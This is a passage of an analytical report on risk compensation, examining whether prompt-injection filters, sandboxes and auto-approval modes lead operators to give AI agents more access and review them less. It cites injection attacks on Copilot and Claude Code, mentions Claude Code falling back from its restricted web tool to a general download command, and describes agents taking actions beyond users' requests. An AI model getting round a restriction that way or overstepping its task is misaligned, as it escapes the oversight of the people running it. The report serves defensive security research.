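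The CSP study's warning about trusted lists applies almost directly to prompt injection. The EchoLeak and SearchLeak attacks on Copilot, like many CSP bypasses, used listed services that could do more than whoever listed them had expected. A developer who needs such a list should keep it short and check what each entry can do.

Nonces are harder to transfer to language models. A browser that enforces nonces won't run a script without the right unpredictable code. Choi and colleagues put similar codes on the names of data fields, but this stopped fewer than half of the data attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Attackers can't guess the code in either case, but a language model reads it along with everything else and may still accept text that lacks it.

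The case against magic quotes and the XSS Auditor was strong partly because developers had better options. Programmers who relied on magic quotes were putting off a switch to prepared statements, which would have removed the SQL injection flaw. Developers of AI agents have no equivalent fix for prompt injection, as the NCSC's David C argued in comparing the two. Removing a weak prompt injection filter could therefore make an agent less secure, and the removal of magic quotes isn't a good reason to do it.

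A filter can still distract developers from limiting what an agent may do. CaMeL, which separates the user's request from outside data, comes closest to a prepared statement in SQL, though neither checks whether the data is true. Unlike a database, which can store text without interpreting it, an agent usually has to interpret outside text to be useful.

Shiflett's complaint about hidden errors also applies to agents. If a filter silently removes injections, developers may not notice that the model behind it would have obeyed them. They should test the agent with the filter on and off, and log what it removes. They should also note which other parts of the system assume the filter is there, because even a bad protection is hard to remove once other people's software depends on it, as WordPress found.

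The history of chip cards suggests checking for an older route that still works when the new one fails. Criminals used the magnetic stripe this way, and Claude Code did something similar when it switched from its restricted web tool to a general download command. Blocking the fallback may help more than strengthening the tool the agent has stopped using.

Fraud is also easier to count than prompt injection. A cardholder can find a false payment on a statement, and banks have to decide who covers it, but a user may never learn that an assistant left a deadline out of a summary. Even with much better records, observers in 2008 could easily have misjudged chip cards. To know whether a fix for an agent has worked, an operator would need to count incidents through every channel for several years, including channels the vendor doesn't pay for.

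## Studies of whether protected computer users take more risks

Chip cards changed what criminals did, but a protection can also lead the people it protects to take more risks. Security researchers have looked for this effect, called risk compensation, among computer users since about 2010, borrowing the idea from an older argument about car safety.

### Peltzman and the safer car

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have several safety features, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman compared this prediction with the actual death figures and found that the rules had not reduced fatalities at all, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. His data implied that the devices saved some people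 inside cars, but that more pedestrians died and there were more nonfatal accidents. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by taking more risks.

Other economists soon reached different conclusions. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct benefits appeared to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with more detailed data and found that the safety rules had saved many lives, with little or no offsetting behavior. National death totals also depend on who drives, how far and how fast, so these estimates can change a good deal with the data and the model.

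Risk homeostasis is a stronger claim than risk compensation, and the psychologist Gerald Wilde defended it for decades. *Risk homeostasis in information security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017) explains that Wilde thought each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior to stay at it. In his view, if a seat belt lowers the risk below the target, the driver speeds up until the risk is back where it was.

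Suppose again that a fix would prevent four of an operator's ten yearly incidents if nobody changed their behavior. With partial compensation, the operator would have between six and ten incidents a year. Homeostasis predicts ten, which is the break-even point in the earlier formula for extra use. If homeostasis were true, no technical fix, narrow or broad, would reduce harm for long, and only a change in how much risk people accept would help. With partial compensation, a fix still helps, but less than its test results suggest.

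Taking more risks because of a protection can also be worthwhile. Renaud and Warkentin give the example of people who were more willing to shop online with a credit card because they knew the bank would refund fraudulent charges.

### Malware on protected computers

The most often cited result for computers came from an experiment on a different question, whether people would run an unknown program for money. In September 2010, Christin, Egelman and colleagues, in *It's All About The Benjamins*, offered people on the online job site Mechanical Turk a small payment to download a program and run it for an hour. The program was harmless, but the participants could not know that. Of those who viewed the task, 22% ran the program when it paid one cent and 43% when it paid one dollar.

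In all, 965 people ran it, and the program sent the researchers a list of what else was running on each computer. They compared the names on these lists with databases of known malware and security software:

| Computers | Number | Share with malware |
|---|---|---|
| With security software | 766 | 17.6% |
| Without security software | 199 | 11.6% |

Christin and colleagues suggested that people with security software may take more risks because they "blindly trust the software to fully protect them." They cited Peltzman for the general idea.

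The correlation is statistically significant but very weak, at 0.066 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The estimated gap of six percentage points is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about one to 11 points.

The main difficulty is that the causation could run the other way. People who have had a virus, or who visit risky sites, have more reason to install security software. The following invented example shows how this could produce a similar gap even if the software works and nobody changes their behavior because of it:

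| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-takers | 285 people, 36% infected | 15 people, 54% infected |
| Cautious users | 490 people, 6% infected | 210 people, 9% infected |
| Everyone | 775 people, 17% infected | 225 people, 12% infected |

Here the software cuts each person's chance of infection by a third. The protected group still has more infections because it includes nearly all the risk-takers.

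Recognizing programs by name also meant that malware posing as security software could be counted as protection, and Christin and colleagues thought it likely that some had been. About 135 of the computers counted as protected had malware. If only 12 of those had a fake security program and no real one, moving them to the unprotected group would make the two infection rates almost equal. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since some malware switches off real security software.

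The experiment also couldn't test whether people with security software were more likely to run the unknown program. The researchers saw the list of programs only for people who ran it, so they couldn't tell how many of the others had security software.

In forum comments, Mechanical Turk workers rated the task as legitimate partly because their antivirus software had not flagged it. But antivirus programs mostly look for malware that someone has already identified, so the lack of a warning was little evidence that a brand-new program was safe. These workers misunderstood what their software covered, much as an operator might take the lack of an alert from an injection filter as proof that an email is safe.

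A random half of the downloads requested administrator access, which made newer versions of Windows ask the user for permission. The permission prompt had no observable effect on whether people ran the program. This result fits Meta's warning that users may approve an agent's requests without reading them, though it isn't risk compensation.

### Who installs antivirus software

*Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior*, by Pearman, Kumar and colleagues, looked at whether people install updates promptly. If antivirus software makes people careless, those who have it should put off updates more often. The researchers observed more than 200 Windows users on their own computers for over a year. They also surveyed 249 people, 114 from the observed group and 135 from Mechanical Turk.

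Antivirus owners were not significantly more likely than users without it to have switched off Windows updates entirely, according to the observations, or to delay or decline them, according to the survey.

This is some evidence against a large effect, but a study of this size could easily miss a moderate one. Suppose a fifth of 200 users had no antivirus software, as in the Mechanical Turk experiment, and a fifth of all users had switched off updates. The share who had switched off updates would then have to differ by about 14 percentage points between users with and without antivirus software to be statistically significant. The researchers called their findings preliminary and wanted larger samples.

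One clear difference in the survey was that antivirus owners were more likely to have had viruses in the past. The reported test result works out to a correlation of about 0.25, almost four times as strong as the one between security software and current malware in the earlier experiment. Infections may lead people to install protection, but the result also fits the opposite explanation, that protected people behave carelessly and catch more viruses.

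The survey's written answers are just as ambiguous. One respondent liked to "poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up afterward. Pearman and colleagues read this as a sign of risk compensation. It may be, but the person might have explored just as much without antivirus software and installed it because of that habit. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the person did before installing it.

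### Jardine's survey of antivirus customers

In *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than nonusers to report a security incident in the past year. The difference remained after he corrected statistically for possible reverse causation and for the effects of information.

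He also asked people how risky they considered various uses of email. Nonusers who saw more risk were somewhat less likely to report an incident, but there was no such pattern among antivirus users. One interpretation is that nonusers avoid the dangers they see, while antivirus users leave them to the software. This is better evidence for compensation than the difference in incidents alone, because it relates what people believe to what happens to them.

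The harmful effect also faded, by about seven percentage points for each year of use. After five years, the relationship between how risky people thought email was and their chance of an incident no longer differed between antivirus users and nonusers. Jardine interprets this pattern as a revised form of risk homeostasis, in which a new security product can make things worse at first but makes little or no difference in the long run.

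Reverse causation would also produce this fading. Someone might suffer an attack in March and buy antivirus software in April. If they answered the survey that December, they would count as a new customer with an incident in the past year. Four years later, they would be a long-standing customer, and the incident would be too old to report. New customers would therefore report more incidents than long-standing ones even if the software had no effect on anyone's behavior. Jardine's correction should remove some of this bias, but unlike random assignment, it depends on assumptions about why people buy the software.

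Self-reports are also uncertain because antivirus software alerts people to threats they might otherwise miss. The one-year decline is larger than the entire gap in malware that Christin and colleagues measured on actual computers, so the two studies may have measured different things.

### An experiment on checking for intruders

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which participants decided how often to check a system for intrusions. They were penalized for each check and for every moment an intrusion went undetected. When security improved, participants monitored the system less well. The paper describes this effect as significant, but it did not fully offset the benefit of the added security.

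This is direct evidence of partial compensation, and it is closer to an agent operator's situation than the antivirus studies are, because an operator also has to decide how often to spend time reviewing an agent's actions.

A safer system does justify some reduction in checking. Let α be the average time between incidents, C₁ the cost of one check and C₂ the cost of each second that an incident goes undetected. The best time between checks is then approximately

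x = √(2αC₁/C₂).

The formula balances the cost of checking against the cost of undetected incidents, which run on average for half the time between checks. The researchers chose the costs so that the best answer was also the intuitive one. If incidents came every 30 seconds on average, participants should check every 30 seconds, so a check cost as much as 15 seconds of undetected intrusion.

Suppose a new protection then halves the number of incidents, so that α rises from 30 to 60 seconds. (This example is illustrative and not a result of the experiment.) With an undetected second costing one unit, the costs per second are:

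| System | Seconds between checks | Checking | Undetected incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Safer | 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Safer | 42 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Safer | 60 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Safer | 102 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The combined burden of incidents and checks is lowest when someone checks every 42 seconds. Damage from incidents then falls to 0.35 instead of 0.25, which gives up about 40% of the reduction, but the saving from fewer checks is larger. If they check every 60 seconds, damage returns to its original level, yet the combined burden is still a quarter lower than before. They would have to wait 102 seconds between checks to lose the whole benefit.

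Whether compensation cancels the benefit of a fix therefore depends on whose interests we count. An operator who checks every 60 seconds is better off, but customers whose data the agent handles are no safer than without the protection. Peltzman's pedestrians were in a similar position, since they bore some of the risk from drivers' choices without the protection of a seat belt.

The formula also shows how false assurance can make sensible behavior harmful. The operator in the earlier example believed that a fix had cut incidents from ten a year to one, when it had really cut them to six. Using the formula with the believed figure, the operator would wait about 3.2 times as long between checks. With six incidents still occurring each year, the damage from undetected incidents would rise by about 90% from its level before the fix. If the operator had known the true figure, they would have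 waited only 1.3 times as long, and the damage would have fallen by about 23%.

This calculation applies to harm that continues until somebody notices it, such as false instructions in an agent's stored memory, but not to a stolen password, because an earlier check can't undo the theft.

An important limitation of the experiment is that participants could choose whether to buy the extra security. Cautious people may be more likely both to buy protection and to keep checking, which would hide some of the compensation, so the researchers expect their result to understate the effect. But it could overstate the effect if some people bought security because they disliked checking. The task also lacked the consequences of a real intrusion, and a short experiment can't show whether people would go back to their old habits after a few months.

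Participants also made a mistake unrelated to the added security. They changed how often they checked in response to recent incidents, even though incidents occurred at random and recent ones didn't help predict the next. This somewhat supports the earlier inference from Rehberger's argument, that a filter could make operators careless by lengthening the time between incidents.

### Other experiments and a survey of employees

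Yaakov, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *User detection of threats with different security measures*, also ran an experiment in which participants chose their own security settings but did not adjust their behavior optimally to them. This makes homeostasis less plausible, because a person who can't match their behavior to a known setting is unlikely to restore their risk to an exact target.

In companies, the person who takes the risk often isn't the one who chose the protection. *Risk compensation behaviors on cascaded security choices* (Henkenjohann and Trenz, 2022) proposed an experiment in which an organization makes some security decisions and individuals make others. Security decisions about an AI agent are usually divided the same way. The developer builds the filter, an employer sets the permissions and an employee decides what to hand over to the agent, so each of them could take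 less care because of what the others have done.

Greulich, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Contrasting Effects of Trust in Organizational Security Practices and Protective Structures*, surveyed 380 employees. Those who believed their organization had strong protections in place tended to be more complacent about security, while those who believed it treated them well when making security demands were more committed, less complacent and more willing to take precautions.

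The results for the two kinds of trust suggest that a company can encourage confidence in its security without making employees careless, perhaps by explaining what it still needs them to do. But the survey measured what employees said they intended to do, which is weak evidence of what they do. Conscientious employees may also trust their employer's security more, in which case the trust didn't cause the precautions.

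People can also become overconfident with a tool that offers no protection. In a 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues, 47 people worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used an early OpenAI model, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of code from current models. The result also isn't an example of risk compensation, because the assistant was meant to help people write code, not to make them safer.

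### Why the effect is hard to establish

Renaud and Warkentin explain why researchers have argued about risk compensation for half a century without settling the matter. To test it properly, researchers would have to vary the danger people face and watch how they respond, but ethical rules prevent them from exposing participants to real harm. In a simulation, participants risk nothing and may simply try to win. Researchers could give them money to lose, but few academic budgets allow sums large enough to matter.

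Studies outside the laboratory involve real danger, but many other things change at the same time. Renaud and Warkentin suggest comparing two organizations, one of which uses an email service that is better at catching phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening malware). If employees there knew about the better protection and clicked on more of the malicious links that reached them, this would suggest compensation. But the organizations would need similar policies, training and control over their employees, and it would be hard to rule out every other difference.

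A clear change in behavior doesn't prove that people have a target level of risk. They may act differently because they feel more in control, get used to a danger or copy their colleagues. Some critics reject Wilde's theory altogether, and two of them compared it to the belief that the Earth is flat. Wilde and his colleagues acknowledged that controlled experiments had not confirmed it.

In an experiment by Streff and Geller, which Renaud and Warkentin describe, people who first drove without a seat belt and then with one drove faster once they had it on. When the researchers instead compared separate groups of drivers with and without belts, they found no difference. Drivers seem to have reacted to the change in protection more than to the protection itself. If computer users do the same, a fix added while people are already using an agent could affect their behavior more than one that was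 there from the start. The antivirus studies, which mostly compared different people at one time, could miss such an effect.

Renaud and Warkentin also apply four conditions from the safety researcher James Hedlund under which people are more likely to compensate for a protection: they notice it, it affects them personally, they have something to gain from changing their behavior, and they are free to change it. Antivirus software often doesn't meet the first condition because it runs in the background. Weak results for antivirus software therefore don't rule out a stronger reaction to a protection that people notice.

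Protections against prompt injection vary widely in how many of these conditions they meet. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, and a customer who never read about the flaw had no reason to act differently afterward. A company could meet all four conditions if it reads about a lower attack success rate while deciding what to connect to its agent. It knows about the protection, expects to save work by giving the agent more access and is free to do so. The same fix could therefore lead people to take more or less extra risk, depending on how the developer announces it.

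### How much weight the studies can bear

The monitoring experiment deserves the most weight because it observed how people behaved when security improved, in a task with a known best answer. The year-long observational study by Pearman and colleagues comes next. It recorded an actual precaution on people's own computers, but it had no random assignment and too few participants to detect a modest effect. Christin and colleagues measured infections directly, but only once, so they could not tell whether the malware or the security software came first. Jardine did more to address that problem but relied on people's memories of incidents. The survey by Greulich and colleagues is the weakest evidence about behavior, but it helps explain why some people might relax and others not.

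Together these studies make it plausible that people give up part of a fix's benefit by taking more risks, but they don't establish that people give up all of it. In the experiment, added security still left people better off, and the studies that seem to show protected people faring worse are the most open to reverse causation. None of the studies provides a reliable percentage for how much of the benefit is lost, so it would be a mistake to use one in the earlier calculations as if it had been measured.

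The participants were also mostly ordinary computer users and employees, not developers who decide what an agent may do. Overconfidence might lead a home user with antivirus software to visit a few more dubious websites, but the same degree of overconfidence in a developer could add far more exposure, because a developer can connect an agent to every mailbox in a company with a single change. But developers can also read test results, set permissions in advance and have colleagues review the decision. The antivirus studies can't show which of these differences matters more.

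Even if studies proved that protected users take somewhat more risks, that would not be a reason to withhold a protection that works. Renaud and Warkentin recall the worry that vaccinating girls against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, would make teenagers feel invincible and encourage promiscuity. Health authorities went ahead anyway. If they hadn't, many teenagers would have remained vulnerable to a serious disease because of an effect that researchers were still debating.

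## How people who run agents respond to added protection

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some operators a new prompt injection defense and then compared the permissions they granted with those granted by operators without it. The closest evidence comes from an experiment on a different kind of protection, usage figures from AI companies, and surveys of developers. Most of it concerns coding agents, which often ask for permission before running a command.

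### An experiment with three permission designs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. A third group first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing for each whether the agent should go ahead, never do it or ask every time.

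| Group | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on everything | 18.0 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model screened first | 10.0 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules first | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. This could be risk compensation, if writing rules made them feel they had already been careful. But Yan couldn't determine why they approved more. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to their actual protection.

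The second group is more like operators who add a filter. If people relax once a model has screened an agent's actions, they should approve more of the requests left for them to review. The second group's approval rate was only about six percentage points higher than the first group's, which could be chance. But people may be suspicious of requests that a model has declined to approve, and that would hide some relaxation by lowering the approval rate.

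### Fewer prompts and more access

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each file change, shell command and network request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which lets the agent change files in its workspace but blocks network access by default, and prompts fell by 84%. We can learn little about users' choices from this before-and-after comparison, because the sandbox removes prompts by design. It would be more useful to know whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, because there were fewer of them, or less carefully, because they felt safer.

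OpenAI has been more explicit about reducing supervision. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a mode of its coding agent Codex in which a second agent reviews any action that would leave the sandbox. In their illustration, based on use within OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review. The reviewer approved 713, and only three led the agent to stop and ask a person. They write that the mode gives them more confidence in running long tasks unsupervised.

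Anthropic has also given its agents more access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier, according to *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). It credits safeguards and better training with making failures less likely. In the earlier calculation of how much extra use cancels a fix, the added access increases the damage one failure can do. This may be worthwhile, since Anthropic says its developers get more done, but the account doesn't show how much any single protection contributed.

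A protection can also lead people to give an agent less freedom, if they would otherwise have turned the checks off. For these users, an automatic reviewer adds a check. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

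### When it makes sense to stop reviewing

Anthropic tested whether people lose much protection by handing approval to Auto Mode's classifier. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while Auto Mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands. Of the 116 commands that Auto Mode would have missed, the testers refused six.

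Someone who reviews prompts the way these testers did would therefore give up very little by relying on Auto Mode. More dangerous commands would get through only if the agent attempted nearly eight times as many. Use seems to have grown much less than that. Anthropic says that among business customers who adopted Auto Mode, its users ship about 25% more proposed code changes. That comparison isn't randomized, and a count of code changes leaves out any new access the agent received.

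The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. A careful reviewer could lose protection by switching to auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. A person who catches nine out of ten such actions would probably be worse off after switching, and Anthropic calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action.

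These results don't carry over to narrow mitigations, because Auto Mode covers many kinds of action, while a fix for one type of link gives people no reason to stop reviewing shell commands.

### Three explanations for greater freedom

An operator who gives an agent more freedom may be responding sensibly to better protection, may be tired of approving things, or may believe a protection covers more than it does. Each explanation predicts something different:

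| Explanation | When freedom should grow | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Justified response | After a real improvement, and mainly for the actions it covers | Evidence that the protection fails |
| Fatigue | As prompts accumulate, even if protection stays the same | Fewer and clearer prompts |
| Misplaced confidence | After an announcement, including for actions the fix doesn't cover | Learning what the fix leaves open |

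Fatigue has the best support. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, although their protection had not changed. They may also have learned to expect harmless requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without approval, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce.

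A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue, however. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but if 98% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 98%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach. The difference between this 97% and the earlier 93% isn't evidence of a trend either, because Anthropic doesn't describe the sample for either figure.

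In other usage data, experienced users give agents more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of work steps instead of 5%, so some may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching for trouble.

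Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, using data from people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Anyone with 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The study also notes that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste.

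There is also some evidence that people respond to how well an agent performs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. This sensible caution depends on users noticing the mistake. If an injection makes the agent copy a file without the user noticing, the user sees a finished task and may trust the agent more.

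Usage data alone can't separate the three explanations. Suppose a company stops requiring approval for outgoing email a week after its vendor announces a new filter. The log entry would be the same whether the manager had studied the test results, was tired of approval requests or wrongly thought the filter also screened calendar invitations. Vendors also release new models and change default settings over the same period. When Anthropic made Auto Mode the default in August 2026, its use would have risen even if nobody's opinion of it had changed.

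### What developers say about their own habits

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% said the same if safeguards limited risky actions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" because the agent kept asking for similar permissions.

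These answers suggest that protection leads people to grant agents more permissions, at least by their own account. They don't show whether people grant too many. An isolated environment is a good reason to let an agent delete files inside it, but a poor reason to let the agent read private email if it can still reach the internet.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. But the researchers found no significant link between autonomy in any of 11 activities and the use of any of ten safeguards. If safeguards strongly encouraged developers to give agents more autonomy, some link should have appeared. A survey of this size could easily miss a weaker effect. Cautious developers may also both install safeguards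 and grant less autonomy, which would hide such an effect.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. General warnings may therefore do little to make people more careful, though hearing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless.

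Neither survey compared what people believed about their injection defenses with what those defenses covered. In the closest result, from Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood their agent's behavior, yet 62.6% had doubts about the actions agents claimed to be taking. This makes misplaced confidence plausible, but the survey did not measure it.

### How companies word their announcements

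Companies usually say that some risk remains, but they less consistently say where. In its August announcement, Anthropic says Auto Mode "does not eliminate risk" and advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Its sandbox documentation is more useful to someone setting permissions. It explains that one version restricts shell commands but not the built-in file tools or connected outside tools, and that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read.

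Test results can mislead even when a company reports them accurately. Anthropic announced that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in Auto Mode. It also reported that, without permission checks or added safeguards, the latest models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks. Auto Mode therefore had almost nothing left to prevent in this test, and the models' own resistance explains most of the result. The testers had developed the attacks against an older model, so the result was also weak evidence about attackers who adapt to the new ones. Later that month, Rehberger published his successful attack on Claude Code in Auto Mode.

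Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI's reviewer "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". In their results table, they report that it caught 99.3% of simulated injection attacks, but they note in a footnote that this covers only three kinds of attack. The figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious, which may be right, but a customer worried about deleted files needs the 90.2% figure.

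Employees can also sound more confident than the documents. Willison (2026) quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, shortly before the August announcement: "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the announcement, her colleague Thariq Shihipar suggested the title "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison agreed that Auto Mode is better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. A developer who heard only the employees' remarks would have little reason to keep private data away from the agent.

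### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could test this by giving every operator the same narrow fix, such as one that screens email for injections but not calendar invitations or web pages, and varying only what they read about it. One group would read nothing, a second would read a typical announcement, and a third would read the same announcement with a list of the channels the fix does not cover.

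All participants would then set up an agent for the same work, choosing which accounts it may use and which actions need approval. As in Yan's experiment, the agent would later request some actions that nobody had asked for. The groups would see the same number of approval prompts, so fatigue couldn't easily explain a difference between them. Participants' pay should depend on both finishing tasks and avoiding leaks.

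If the second group gave the agent more access to email than the first, that could be justified, depending on how well the filter works. Giving it more access to the calendar would suggest misplaced confidence, since the filter doesn't protect the calendar. If the third group didn't make that mistake, listing the filter's limits would be an effective and very easy remedy. If it did, people may be reacting to a general impression that the product is safe, and better wording wouldn't be enough.

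The researchers should also ask participants how many incidents they expect in a year, then attack copies of their setups with the filter on and off. The first group's expectations and its results with the filter off would give estimates of believed and actual harm without the fix (B₀ and H₀). The second group's expectations and its results with the filter on would give estimates of believed and actual harm with the fix (B₁ and H₁). The attacks must use several channels and adapt to the filter, and the researchers would need to estimate how often real attackers try each channel.

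If 30% of the first group granted calendar access, detecting a rise to 40% in the second would take about 350 people per group, or 1,050 across three groups, which is almost exactly the number of testers Anthropic hired. A vendor could also run the test on real customers by varying its release notes, assigning whole companies to a group so that colleagues all see the same notes. It could track customers' permission settings for several months to see whether any effect fades, then send everyone the full list of limits.
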